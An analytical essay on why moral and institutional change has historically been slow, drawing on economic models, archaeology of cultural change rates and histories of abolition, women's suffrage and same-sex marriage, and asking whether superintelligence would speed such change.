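# Why moral and institutional change is slow, and whether superintelligence would speed it up within a century or two

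## What is the question, and what would count as a large difference?

Societies have usually taken decades or centuries to change what they hold to be right and the rules their members live under, even where people had made the case for change long before. The question is whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, would alter the pace or course of this moral and institutional change enough to matter within one or two centuries.

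The American legal response to workplace accidents is a fair example of this slowness. About 3.5 million American men worked in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade in 1870, and about 15 million did by 1910, many of them beside machines that could maim or kill. For most of that time, an injured man had to sue under the common law of negligence, which had developed in an age of hand tools. He lost if the employer could show that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, that the worker had been careless, or that a fellow worker was at fault. Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884. No American state had a general one in force before 1910, but forty had one within the next ten years.

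Ignorance does not explain the delay, since a working model had existed abroad for a quarter of a century. The length of the delay depends on the starting point, and is twenty-six years counted from the German scheme or forty counted from 1870, when industrial accidents were probably already common. The sociologist William Fielding Ogburn called such intervals "cultural lag". *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* records that his idea was popular from the 1920s through the 1950s but regularly criticized as subjective. The criticism is fair, because much of the measured slowness depends on when someone decides the need for a reform began.

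### The terms

Moral change is a lasting shift in what a society holds to be right, permitted or owed, whether or not the shift is an improvement. Moral progress is moral change that is an improvement by some stated standard. Two people can agree that a society's views on divorce have changed but disagree about whether the change is progress. The distinction is easy to lose because people usually call both "progress". *Speeding up development*, an entry in the effective altruism movement's online wiki, includes expected changes in values, laws and political systems among the things people might hasten, and notes that calling these changes progress may wrongly imply that they are good.

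An institution is a durable set of rules that shapes how people act. The economic historian Douglass North distinguished formal rules, such as constitutions, laws and property rights, from informal ones, such as taboos, customs and codes of conduct. A parliament can repeal a law quickly, but it cannot repeal a custom, and a new law that conflicts with custom may have little effect in practice.

Discussions of superintelligence usually start from a definition the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in the late 1990s. His essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, explicitly including general wisdom and social skills as well as scientific creativity. The definition doesn't specify how it would be built, so a large collective of AI systems could qualify as well as a single one.

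"Transformative AI" refers to AI's effects on humanity, whereas "superintelligence" refers to what a system can do, as the AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* points out. Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. People often miss how high this bar is. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) judged that AI's effects on business, and surveillance that might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments, still fall far short of that bar.

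Transformative AI is defined as AI that has very large effects, so it would change society a great deal by definition. Whether superintelligence would do so is an open question, because a system could in principle outthink everyone alive and still leave marriage, property and religion roughly as they were.

### Four levels of social change

Society as a whole is too coarse a unit for discussing the speed of change, because its parts change at different rates. Oliver Williamson's *The New Institutional Economics* (2000) divides society into four levels, each with its own typical interval between major changes.

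| Level | What belongs to it | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Social embeddedness | Customs, traditions, norms, religion | Centuries or millennia |
| 2. Institutional environment | Constitutions, laws, property rights, the branches of government | Decades or centuries |
| 3. Governance | Contracts and the way firms and agencies organise their dealings | One to ten years |
| 4. Allocation of resources | Prices and quantities produced | Continuous |

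Each level constrains the one beneath it. A firm chooses its contracts within the law, and lawmakers work within the limits set by custom. Lower levels also influence higher ones, though Williamson mostly sets that aside. His example of formal rules changing slowly is the European Union, which in 2000 had been "in progress" for fifty years and was, in his view, still at an early stage. He allows that war, occupation or financial crisis occasionally interrupts this pattern of slow change.

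These intervals are only orders of magnitude. Williamson begins by admitting that economists are still very ignorant about institutions. His scheme also has no level for technology, which is an awkward gap for anyone who wants to apply it to AI. He mentions technology at the end, says that technical and organisational innovation work in tandem, and leaves it to others to treat them together.

Even so, the scheme narrows the dispute. Two hundred years allows at least twenty rounds of reorganisation in firms and agencies, perhaps a handful of major changes in constitutions and basic law, and possibly less than one full turnover of custom and religion. Prices and company structures would almost certainly respond quickly to superintelligence, so the disagreement is about law and custom. The size of any acceleration matters greatly there, because a tenfold speed-up would fit two thousand years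 of change into two hundred, and Williamson would expect even religion and custom to change over two thousand years.

### The argument from slow history

The case for expecting little effect from superintelligence goes roughly as follows.

1. Moral and institutional change has been slow, even when people already knew the case for it.
2. The causes of this slowness are not a shortage of intelligence.
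3. Superintelligence supplies only intelligence.
4. Therefore a society one or two centuries after superintelligence would have much the same values and institutions as it would have had without it.

Most parties accept that change has been slow, though they disagree about how often sudden breaks interrupt it. That leaves open what past slowness shows about the future. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide the wider debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to alter society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They attribute much of the disagreement to differing views of history, and they stress that a transformationalist must assume that the historical process stays much the same over the long run. The argument from slow history needs a similar assumption, but it projects forward the inertia of custom and law rather than the growth of technology. Neither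 pattern is guaranteed to continue, and it may not be possible for both to.

People who expect superintelligence to accelerate social change mainly dispute premise 2. They think a good part of past delay was due to unfinished intellectual work, because nobody had devised the reform, tested it, or found terms that the losers would accept. The history of American accident law is evidence against this view, at least with respect to devising the reform. Evidence from the remote past is more mixed. *Why everything might have taken so long* (Grace 2017) collects readers' guesses about why early humans took so long to invent even simple things. One guess is that so few people were alive between 50,000 and 28,000 years ago that they did less thinking in total than humanity has done in the last hundred years. Other guesses involve obstacles besides a lack of thinking. For example, an inventor might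 shame his peers or offend received wisdom, and chariots are of little use without roads. These are conjectures about tools, not morals, but they make it unlikely that slowness has a single cause.

Premise 3 faces two objections. The first is that if superintelligence includes wisdom and social skill, as Bostrom defines it, then it also includes the ability to persuade, mediate and organise, so "only intelligence" is no longer a small contribution. The second comes from people who fear that change would stop, because whoever controlled such a system might gain wealth and power, which can hold a social order in place whether or not anyone finds it convincing. A defender of the argument can reply by narrowing "intelligence" to the ability to solve well-posed problems. That rescues premise 3, but the argument is then no longer about superintelligence as Bostrom defined it.

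Even if slowness has causes other than a shortage of intelligence, a great deal more intelligence might still weaken those causes, just as aspirin relieves headaches that were not caused by a shortage of aspirin. To reach its conclusion, the argument also needs a stronger second premise, namely that no amount of added intelligence would do much to weaken habit, vested interest, the slow succession of generations, or whatever else holds reform back. That premise has to be shown for each cause separately, and history alone cannot settle it, because no society has yet had that much intelligence.

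The two camps also divide less neatly than the premises suggest. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in under a decade, which puts them very far from the skeptics. Yet they hold that human thought, learning and interaction are hard to speed up, and that many institutions run on rigid schedules. They accept much of the argument from slow history about people and institutions, but reject its conclusion because they think fast technology would force institutions that had not sped up to make consequential decisions that are hard to reverse.

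### Measuring the difference

To judge whether superintelligence makes a large difference, we have to compare two futures of the same society, one with superintelligence and one without it, 100 and 200 years after it arrives in the first. Today is the wrong baseline because a century of ordinary history would produce a large difference anyway. The society without superintelligence keeps everything else, including AI that falls short of superintelligence.

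In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws one curve for the value of humanity's future by default and another for its value if some action is taken. He takes the area between the curves as the value of the action. He also mentions, but sets aside, a picture that is more useful for moral change in the neutral sense, in which a society is a point in a space of many dimensions and its history is a path through that space. Two futures can then follow the same path at different speeds or follow different paths.

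To compare speeds, let S(t) be the state of the society without superintelligence after t years, and S\*(t) its state with superintelligence. In definitions adapted from Ord, an advancement is a one-off head start of d years, so S\*(t) = S(t + d). A speed-up moves the society along the same path g times as fast, so S\*(t) = S(gt), and a slow-down is the case where g is below 1. The gap stays at d years after an advancement but keeps widening under a speed-up.

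Any threshold for a "large" difference is a choice. A reasonable one is a century's worth of ordinary change in customs and basic rules, about the distance between 1925 and 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of changes in that century includes the uptake of universal human rights, decolonisation and two waves of feminism, but also the spread of fascism and state communism, so there was a great deal of moral change and by no means all of it was progress. By this threshold, change has to be twice as fast to make a large difference by year 100, or 1.5 times as fast to make one by year 200. If change is only 10% faster, after two centuries society is just twenty years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, which few people would notice. If change is half as fast, society is a hundred years behind by year 200, which also counts as a large difference.

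A single factor g is an idealisation. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), observes that if only some domains advance, the others may hold them back. He also distinguishes how soon humanity gets somewhere from where it is going. A change of direction can matter a great deal even if the pace stays the same. Suppose that one household in five follows some practice, and that the share would shrink by half a percent of itself each year without superintelligence but grow by half a percent with it. After five years the two shares are 19.5 and 20.5 percent, too close for a survey to tell apart reliably. After a hundred years they are 12 and 33 percent, and after two hundred they are 7 and 54 percent.

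Writers on the very long run sometimes use a stricter test. *Past and future trajectory changes* counts a change of course only if its effects are extremely long-lasting and would not have come about a little later anyway. That is too strict for a period of one or two centuries, because it excludes a reform that arrives fifty years early, even though two generations live under it who otherwise would not have.

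The future without superintelligence also has to be forecast, and forecasts of this kind go wrong quickly. Fisher and Severini recall that in 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at around 72 percent, but in the United States it is now about 92 percent. The economist Daron Acemoglu declines to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead. Such caution is even more important for customs and constitutions, which are harder to measure than internet use. The difference between the futures with and without superintelligence is somewhat easier to forecast than either future alone, because the effects of a shock that would hit both, such as a pandemic, partly cancel out.

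Three outcomes are in dispute. The first is compression, in which the same amount of moral and institutional change happens in much less calendar time. The second is that superintelligence might have little effect, so that values and institutions at year 100 and year 200 are close to where they would have been without it, however far technology has advanced. The third is that change might slow or stop. The extreme case is lock-in, in which a society's values or institutions become very hard or impossible to change.

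## How slow has change been over thousands of years, and why?

For most of the human past, people used the same kinds of tools all their lives. Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) dates the first stone tools to 3.4 million years ago and the control of fire to about a million years ago, roughly 2.4 million years later. Stone Age people left no written record of their opinions on matters such as marriage, so nearly all the evidence on change over many thousands of years concerns objects.

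In 2017 Katja Grace asked why people with brains like ours took so long to invent basic things. Our remote ancestors may have been slow because they had smaller brains, but humans have been "behaviourally modern" for about 50,000 years, and it is hard to imagine living in the wild for long without wanting a rope. Yet on the dates she used, which the discussion thread *People in general are stupid in all domains, even now* (2018) repeats, rope appeared only 28,000 years ago, the wheel by 4000 BC and writing around 3000 BC. Grace put the delay at about a thousand lifetimes. At fifty years per lifetime, that is roughly right for the wheel and writing, which took about 900 each, but rope took only 440.

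Later archaeology has shown that the wait for rope was shorter than once thought, and there may have been no wait at all. Hardy, Moncel and colleagues (2020), in *Direct evidence of Neanderthal fibre technology and its cognitive and behavioral implications*, describe a piece of cord 6.2 millimetres long and half a millimetre wide, which was found stuck to the underside of a stone flake in a French rock shelter. It is made of three bundles of bark fibre, each twisted in one direction and then plied together in the other, which stops a cord from unravelling. The layer it came from is between 41,000 and 52,000 years old, when Neanderthals lived there. It is still the oldest cord known, according to Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling bast fiber production in Upper Paleolithic North China*. The cord is too thin to count as rope, but Conard and Rots (2024), in *Rope making in the Aurignacian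 of Central Europe*, used experiments to show how people in southwestern Germany made rope with a perforated ivory baton more than 35,000 years ago.

Grace's date of 28,000 years matches the age of some textile impressions in fired clay from Moravia. These are only surviving traces of fibre, and people may have first twisted it much earlier. Plant material rots, and *The invisible plant technology of Prehistoric Southeast Asia* borrows the phrase "the missing majority" for all the prehistoric belongings that have vanished in this way. Part of the apparent delay is therefore due to lost evidence. That may be true of early wooden wheels too. It is less likely to be true of writing, since clay tablets last very well, so a gap of some 45,000 years still needs explaining.

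### Why inventions came slowly

Grace's readers offered dozens of explanations, most of which involve missing prerequisites, small populations, poor transmission, or the social and physical dangers of doing something new.

Many inventions are useless until others exist. A full-time toolmaker needs neighbours with enough spare food to feed him. Some early prerequisites may have been ideas, such as abstraction, or the thought that people can improve their surroundings at all. Movable type existed in China four centuries before Gutenberg, whose press also needed cheap paper, uniform metal letters and a loan. Institutions also have prerequisites. A state cannot run a compensation scheme for injured workers without payrolls, records and some way of pooling risk.

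The suggestion that there were too few people has been formulated most exactly. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions. He adds Malthus's assumption that people turn extra food into extra children, so income per head stays at subsistence. Let L be population, A the level of technology and Y total output.

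1. Output is Y = A·Lᵃ, where a is less than 1 because land is limited.
2. Output per person, Y/L, stays at a fixed subsistence level y. So A = y·L¹⁻ᵃ, and technology grows (1 − a) times as fast as population.
3. Technology grows at the rate bL, where b is inventiveness per person.
4. Population therefore grows at the rate bL/(1 − a).

The growth rate of population is thus proportional to population itself, whereas in ordinary exponential growth the rate is constant. The economist Brad DeLong's note on the paper, also called *Population Growth and Technological Change* (2019), lists populations of about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 50 million in 1000 BC and 170 million in the year 1. Population doubled roughly every 2,500 years between the first two dates and every 570 years between the last two. The growth rate rose about 4.4 times while the typical population rose about 6.5 times, so growth sped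 up as population rose, but less than proportionally.

Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another. According to *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, he found that technology advanced faster where more people lived, which would explain the differences between Eurasia and Africa (counted as one region), the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. There are only four cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming. Still, this is the best historical reason to think that many more minds, including artificial ones, would speed up invention.

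Kremer's mechanism fits moral ideas only in part. A larger population may well think of more reforms, and a reform can be copied freely. But a farmer can use a better plough alone, whereas a new inheritance rule has no effect until the neighbours accept it. Some kinds of cultural change seem not to depend on population size at all. *Regular rates of popular culture change reflect random copying* (Bentley, Lipo and colleagues, 2007) found steady turnover among the most popular songs, first names and dog breeds in the twentieth-century United States, even though the population more than tripled. In the paper's model, people mostly copy one another at random, and turnover depends on how often someone innovates and how long the list of favourites is, not on how many people are copying.

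A society can invent many things and still lose them if it passes knowledge on poorly. A band of two hundred people can remember only a limited amount, and knowledge that one family keeps secret may be lost when the family dies out. Even useful devices spread slowly. According to a chronology in the magazine Sapiens, the bow may have reached South Asia 48,000 years ago, Europe 40,000 years ago and the Americas only 12,000 years ago, though few or no people lived in the Americas for much of that time.

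Forgetting can explain long periods of apparent standstill even when people keep inventing things. In *Game-Changing Innovations*, Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016) simulated a population of N people who each have a chance p of making a major invention in any time step. Each existing invention has a chance q/N of disappearing, since larger groups forget less. The number of inventions n stops growing when gains equal losses (pN = qn/N), at n = pN²/q. Doubling the population quadruples the stock of inventions, and halving the rate of forgetting doubles it. Some rare inventions change these quantities, as farming raised N and writing lowered q, and the number of inventions in the simulation then rises rapidly to a new plateau. The simulation produced long calm periods and sudden bursts without assuming any change in climate or in brains, though Kolodny and colleagues acknowledge that a patchy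 archaeological record can also make gradual change look sudden.

Novelty was dangerous, too. A forager who tried an unfamiliar plant or a new way of hunting could die of it, so it was safer to copy successful elders, including steps whose purpose nobody understood. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, points out that groups also often punish those who depart from their norms. As an example of how stable a complex craft can be, he cites the Japanese sword, which smiths made by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. Of all the explanations for slow invention, punishment for nonconformity applies most directly to morals, because someone who breaks a custom risks her neighbours' goodwill whether or not the custom is good.

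### Fast from year to year, slow over millennia

Perreault's main aim was to find out how fast culture changes compared with animals' bodies. From the archaeological literature he collected 573 rates of change, most of them from North America. Each rate describes one dimension of one kind of object in a population that stayed in the same place, such as the width of stone points, the diameter of clay pipe stems, the thickness of cooking pots or the length of Iroquois longhouses. He set these against 503 rates for living and fossil animals. In both cases the rate is

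r = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| / Δt

where x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the beginning and end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. The logarithms make the changes proportional, so a pot wall that thickens from 5 to 6 millimetres has changed as much as a house that lengthens from 20 to 24 metres.

Artefacts changed faster than animals on average, at 4,709 units against 3,187, but these averages mean little because the measured rate depends heavily on Δt, the time over which change is measured. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the artefact rates fall along a line with a slope of about −0.6. The rate is therefore roughly proportional to Δt^−0.6, and the total change, which is the rate multiplied by Δt, to Δt^0.4.

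In Perreault's fitted model, a typical dimension changes by 2.2 percent over one year and by 42 percent over a thousand years. On a logarithmic scale, these changes are 0.022 and 0.348, so a thousand times as much time brings only about sixteen times as much change. The table compares this with what other kinds of change would produce, given the same change in the first year.

| Kind of change | Logarithmic change over 1,000 years, relative to one year | Factor by which size changes |
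|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 1,000 times | About 3.5 billion |
| Random walk | About 32 times | About 2 |
| Perreault's artefacts | About 16 times | 1.42 |
| Fluctuation around a fixed size | 1 time | 1.02 |

On a steady trend, a three-centimetre arrowhead would end up about 100,000 kilometres long. In a random walk, each year's change is as likely to undo the last one as to add to it, so the typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of time. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) gives slopes of 0 for a steady trend, −0.5 for a random walk and −1 for stasis. Artefacts have a slope of −0.6, which is close to a random walk but slightly more static.

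Change looks slower when it is measured over longer periods, and Perreault mentions two causes that biologists had already proposed for animals. First, reversals cancel out. If stone points get longer for fifty years and then shorter for fifty, each half-century shows rapid change, but the full century shows almost none. Second, function limits how far a trait can change. A point must be light enough to fly and heavy enough to kill, so its size soon stops changing, and the average rate falls as the measured period gets longer.

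Both causes slow change in animals even more than in artefacts. In Perreault's model, culture changes about 1.5 times as fast as biology over one year, but nearly six times as fast over a thousand years. So culture's advantage comes more from how much of its change lasts than from how quickly it changes.

Another possible explanation is measurement error. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, argue that it accounts for most of the pattern in biological data. The error in measuring two bones does not depend on how many years separate them, so dividing it by a short interval produces a larger false rate than dividing it by a long one. O'Meara and Beaulieu took 5,886 rates of change in body size and shuffled the amounts of change at random among the intervals. A curve fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6 percent of the variation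 in the real rates, almost as much as the 86.9 percent explained by a curve fitted to the real data.

Measurements of pots and arrowheads must contain the same kind of error. But error alone would give a slope of −1, with no more total change over a millennium than over a year, and Perreault's artefacts do not show that pattern. Error would mainly inflate the one-year figure. If the true change in a typical year was 1.1 percent instead of 2.2, the thousand-year figure would be almost exactly what a random walk produces. Perreault warns of a bias in the other direction. In the archaeological record, a sudden change of style looks much like one people replacing another, so he probably missed some of the fastest changes by including only populations with clear continuity.

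If values and institutions behave at all like this, the amount of change in a given year is a poor guide to where a society will be in two centuries. When total change grows with time to the power 0.4, running the process ten times as fast takes it only about 2.5 times as far from where it began, while a steady trend sped up by the same amount goes ten times as far. Speed alone doesn't produce lasting change, which requires changes to go mostly in one direction and survive long enough for later ones to build on them.

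A single slope for the whole record can also obscure a trend that happened in bursts. Gingerich found a slope of −0.71 for the brain size of human ancestors over 3.2 million years, which is more static than a random walk, even though brains roughly tripled in size. Most of the growth happened between 2 and 1.5 million years ago and after 700,000 years ago, with a long pause before each period. Institutions might also have short periods when reforms accumulate, separated by centuries of back-and-forth change.

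Perreault's result also casts doubt on some of the apparent acceleration of history. Archaeologists usually measure remote periods over long intervals and recent ones over short intervals, so recent change would look faster even if nothing had sped up. The population figures above have this weakness, because the first growth rate covers 9,000 years and the second only 1,000. With a slope of −0.6, an interval nine times shorter would by itself multiply a measured rate by about 3.7, close to the 4.4-fold rise in the population growth rate. The true distortion is probably smaller, because population was clearly trending upward. Kremer's comparison of isolated regions avoids the problem, because the regions all developed over the same period.

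Even if change really has sped up per year, it may not have sped up per person. *Cultural Evolution as a Non-Stationary Stochastic Process* (2016) proposes measuring cultural time in interactions between people rather than in years. Measured that way, the modern pace would look much slower, because far more people now meet, trade and argue in a year than did in a whole Neolithic century.

### Modern culture and institutions

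Lambert, Leroi and colleagues made a similar comparison for modern culture in 2020. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* reports that they tracked the traits of 17,094 American hit songs from 1960 to 2010, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 articles in a medical journal. They found that these traits changed at about the same rate as those of Darwin's finches and other well-studied animals. Some changes also reverse. Guitar rock, for example, goes out of fashion, starts to sound fresh again and comes back. Inside Science likewise reports that trends reverted over longer periods, so the kind of reversals Perreault describes can cancel out earlier changes within decades.

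The study conflicts with Perreault's finding that culture changes faster than biology even over one year. The two teams used different methods, and the comparison also depends heavily on whether rates are measured per year or per generation. A moth can breed within a year, whereas people take about twenty years. When Perreault recalculated his rates per generation, culture changed faster than biology over every interval. Human culture that changes as fast as moths evolve is therefore changing quite fast for a species that breeds as slowly as ours.

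*Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (2019) concludes that cultural processes are accelerating, which fits badly with the steady turnover that Bentley and colleagues found. It need not contradict Leroi, though, because charts record which titles are popular, and titles can come and go faster while the range of sounds stays the same.

Perreault says it is unclear how far his results extend to social norms, institutions or political structures. Applying them to morals is a loose analogy, because moral rules have no physical dimensions to measure. The part about reversals carries over best. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848, so there were three changes in 54 years but a net change of only one. When a practice is either legal or illegal, the net change can never exceed one, so the measured rate must eventually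 fall as the interval grows.

*Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates* (Currie and Mace, 2014) comes closer to measuring how institutions change. It covers 28 traits that ethnographers recorded in Bantu-speaking societies in Africa and Austronesian-speaking societies in Southeast Asia and the Pacific. Currie and Mace used family trees of the languages to calculate the minimum number of times each trait must have changed since the societies' common ancestors, who lived roughly 3,000 to 5,500 years ago. By this count, roofing materials changed about five times among the Bantu societies and twice among the Austronesian ones. Household organisation changed 39 times in the Bantu group and 49 times in the Austronesian group. Societies gained or lost slavery about 10 times in the Bantu group and 18 or 19 times in the Austronesian group.

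In both groups, traits such as class, inheritance and household organisation changed more often than those related to food and housing, even after Currie and Mace allowed for differences in how finely ethnographers had classified each trait. This doesn't quite fit Williamson's scheme, which has custom changing most slowly, though he was comparing custom with laws and prices, not with food or housing. Currie and Mace's counts do not show the direction of change or its rate per century, so an inheritance rule could still have lasted many generations. But the results make it unlikely that social rules change slowly simply because people never alter them.

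Currie and Mace suggest that the difference comes from how easily people can judge the results. A family learns quickly whether its roof keeps out the rain, and once everyone has found the best local thatch, they have little reason to change it. A bad inheritance rule may do harm for generations before anyone traces the harm to the rule. It also suits some heirs better than others, so those who lose by it have a reason to try to change it. If they succeed, somebody else will have a reason to try to change it again.

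## How long have major moral reforms taken?

From the dates of the major moral reforms of the last few centuries, we can work out how long each reform took to win its first national law after people organised to demand it, how long it then took to spread to most countries, and how long the law took to change what people did. The table gives these delays for three famous successes and for the American ban on alcohol, which was enacted and later repealed.

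| Reform | Demand to first national law | First law to most countries | Law to practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition of slavery | 106 years (Germantown 1688 to France 1794), or 145 to the British act of 1833 | About 90 years (to the 1880s); last country 1981 | 5 years in the British Caribbean; still incomplete worldwide |
| Women's suffrage | 45 years (Seneca Falls 1848 to New Zealand 1893) | About 60 years (to the 1950s); Switzerland 1971 | 10 weeks in New Zealand; 45 years for many black women in the American South |
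| Same-sex marriage | About 30 years (1970 to the Netherlands 2001) | Not reached; 38 countries after 24 years | Weddings on the first day |
| Alcohol prohibition, United States only | 93 years (1826 to 1919) | Never | Never complete; repealed 1933 |

Several of these entries depend on judgement. "Most countries" means more than half of the states that were independent at the time, and in the 1880s most of those were in Europe and the Americas. Including the colonies of Africa and Asia would give a later date for the abolition of slavery.

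### The abolition of slavery

In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent a written protest against slavery to their fellow Quakers. The local meeting thought the matter too weighty to decide and referred it to a regional meeting, which referred it to the yearly meeting, which also declined to decide. The yearly meeting in Philadelphia did not resolve to expel members who kept slaves until 1776. Settling the question took 88 years, even within one small religious group that already disapproved of violence and luxury.

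This is hard to attribute to the difficulty of the argument against slavery. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown observes that nearly every ethical tradition had described slavery as against nature. People could see that it was wrong, but they also saw it as the way the world worked. He compares this to eating meat, which he thinks most of us know is cruel but do anyway.

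Brown told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that Quakers got further than others in opposing slavery because they had no priesthood that could silence a dissenter. They also lived in places like Pennsylvania, where slaves usually made up 5 or 10 percent of the population, so they knew slavery at first hand but could question it without threatening the whole social order. Barbados had many Quakers too, but its economy depended on slave-grown sugar, and the few who objected there were soon silenced. Even in Pennsylvania, Quakers first aimed to settle what it meant to be a Quaker, and only later to reform the rest of the world.

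The American Revolution helped to bring the objection to slavery into wider politics. Patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, so both sides now had a political use for a subject that everyone had preferred to avoid. In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a society in London to end the slave trade, meaning the shipping of captives from Africa. Within a few years its supporters had flooded Parliament with petitions and organised a boycott of slave-grown sugar (Wyman-McCarthy 2023, *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*). The House of Commons voted in 1792 to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords delayed the measure, and a conservative reaction to the French Revolution then set the campaign back. Parliament finally banned the trade in 1807.

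Most abolitionists expected slavery itself to wither once planters could no longer buy new captives. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, wrote that same year that slavery should continue for a while, according to the Acton Institute. But slavery persisted, and according to Brown, campaigners first proposed a register of slaves to catch smuggling and then pressed for milder treatment. When the planters would not cooperate, the campaigners demanded emancipation, gradual at first and later immediate. A large slave revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831 and the reform of Parliament in 1832 helped their campaign, and the abolition act passed in 1833. The act gave slaveholders £20 million, about 40 percent of a year's government spending, and made most of the people it freed keep working for their former masters as "apprentices" until 1838.

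So part of the 26 years between the two British acts was due to a false prediction. Better forecasting might have saved some of that time, but anyone who forecast correctly in 1807 would still have faced a Parliament in which many members had money in the West Indies.

Elsewhere, abolition often came through revolt or war. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose in 1791 and forced the local commissioners to free them in 1793. The government in Paris extended emancipation to all its colonies the next year. When Napoleon reversed the policy, the rebels fought on and founded Haiti in 1804. In the United States, about four million people were still enslaved in 1860. A constitutional amendment freed the last of them in 1865, 177 years after the Germantown protest. According to a historian writing on the website Bunk, slavery would not have ended that year without the Civil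 War, but the war alone was not enough to end it.

Brazil outlawed the import of captives in 1831 under British pressure, but it let traders land several hundred thousand more until British warships began seizing slave ships in its harbours in 1850. In 1871 it passed a law that conditionally freed children born to slave mothers from then on, and in 1888 it freed everyone still enslaved. Mauritania was the last country to abolish slavery, in 1981, and did not make slaveholding a crime until 2007.

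Two hundred years passed between the Germantown petition against slavery in 1688 and Brazil's abolition of slavery in 1888. At that pace, a cause that has only a handful of supporters today could win over most of the world's governments within two centuries without superintelligence. That pace is the baseline for judging whether superintelligence would speed up reform.

Forced labour continued after the legal ownership of people ended. Walk Free's *Global findings* estimates that 49.6 million people, about one in 160, were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021, with 27.6 million in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages. Both numbers had risen significantly over the previous five years, according to UN News' *50 million people in modern slavery* (2022). These figures cover much more than the buying and selling of people, so they cannot be compared directly with the four million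 people enslaved in the United States in 1860. Still, the law has changed much more than practice has. Brown calls the worldwide ban indisputable progress, but also told 80,000 Hours that European powers used the suppression of slavery as an excuse to colonise Africa.

### Votes for women and same-sex marriage

Lucretia Mott and Elizabeth Cady Stanton met in 1840 at an antislavery convention in London that refused to seat women as delegates. In 1848 they helped organise the meeting at Seneca Falls, New York, that called for women's right to vote. New Zealand became the first country to grant that right, in September 1893, and women there voted in a general election ten weeks later.

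Swiss women gained the right to vote in national elections in 1971, 78 years after women in New Zealand. The idea was well known in Switzerland, since nearly all its neighbours had adopted it by 1946. But a change to the federal constitution needed a referendum, and only men could vote in it. They rejected women's suffrage by two to one in 1959 and accepted it by almost the same margin in 1971. The canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden kept women out of its own elections until a federal court overruled it in 1990. In the United States, the national law came in 1920, but many southern states used literacy tests, poll taxes and intimidation to keep black women and men from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The reform took weeks or decades to take effect, depending on whether officials were willing to carry it out.

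The demand for same-sex marriage is much more recent. In 1970 a male couple applied for a marriage licence in Minneapolis, and the next year activists staged a protest at New York City's marriage bureau. The Netherlands held the first legal weddings in 2001. By early 2025, when Thailand's law took effect, 38 countries, counting Taiwan, allowed same-sex marriage. That is about a fifth of the world's countries, and few of the 38 are in Africa or Asia.

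American support for same-sex marriage rose unusually fast and has recently slipped. Gallup (2026) found that in 1996, 27 percent of adults thought the law should recognise same-sex marriages. That share reached 53 percent in May 2011 and 71 percent in 2022 and 2023, an average rise of about 1.7 points a year from 1996 to 2022. It then fell to 69, 68 and, in May 2026, 65 percent. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so chance alone could produce a gap of nearly six points between two polls. The drop from 71 to 65 is barely larger than that, though three falls in a row are harder to attribute to chance. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) say support has flattened after more than two decades of growth, with a continuing decline among Republicans. Republican support fell from 55 percent in 2022 to 37 percent, as Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights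 sinks* (2026) reports, while 87 percent of Democrats are in favour.

The law has not changed with the polls. The US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015 and declined to hear a challenge to that decision in 2025. How easily the earlier rise in support could reverse depends partly on how much of it came from individuals changing their minds.

### Are later reforms faster?

Much of the apparent acceleration in the table depends on where the count starts. Slavery took 106 years from first demand to first law, women's suffrage 45 and same-sex marriage about 30. But the first demand to end slavery came from four men in Germantown, who were hardly a movement, and the first law, the French decree of 1794, owed far more to the rising in Saint-Domingue than to anything Quakers had written. The British act of 1833 came 145 years after Germantown, 46 after the London society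 was founded in 1787, and ten after campaigners founded a new society aimed at slavery itself in 1823. Counted from 1787, abolition took almost exactly as long as women's suffrage. The count for suffrage could also start earlier, in 1791, when Olympe de Gouges published her declaration of the rights of woman in Paris, which would make it 102 years.

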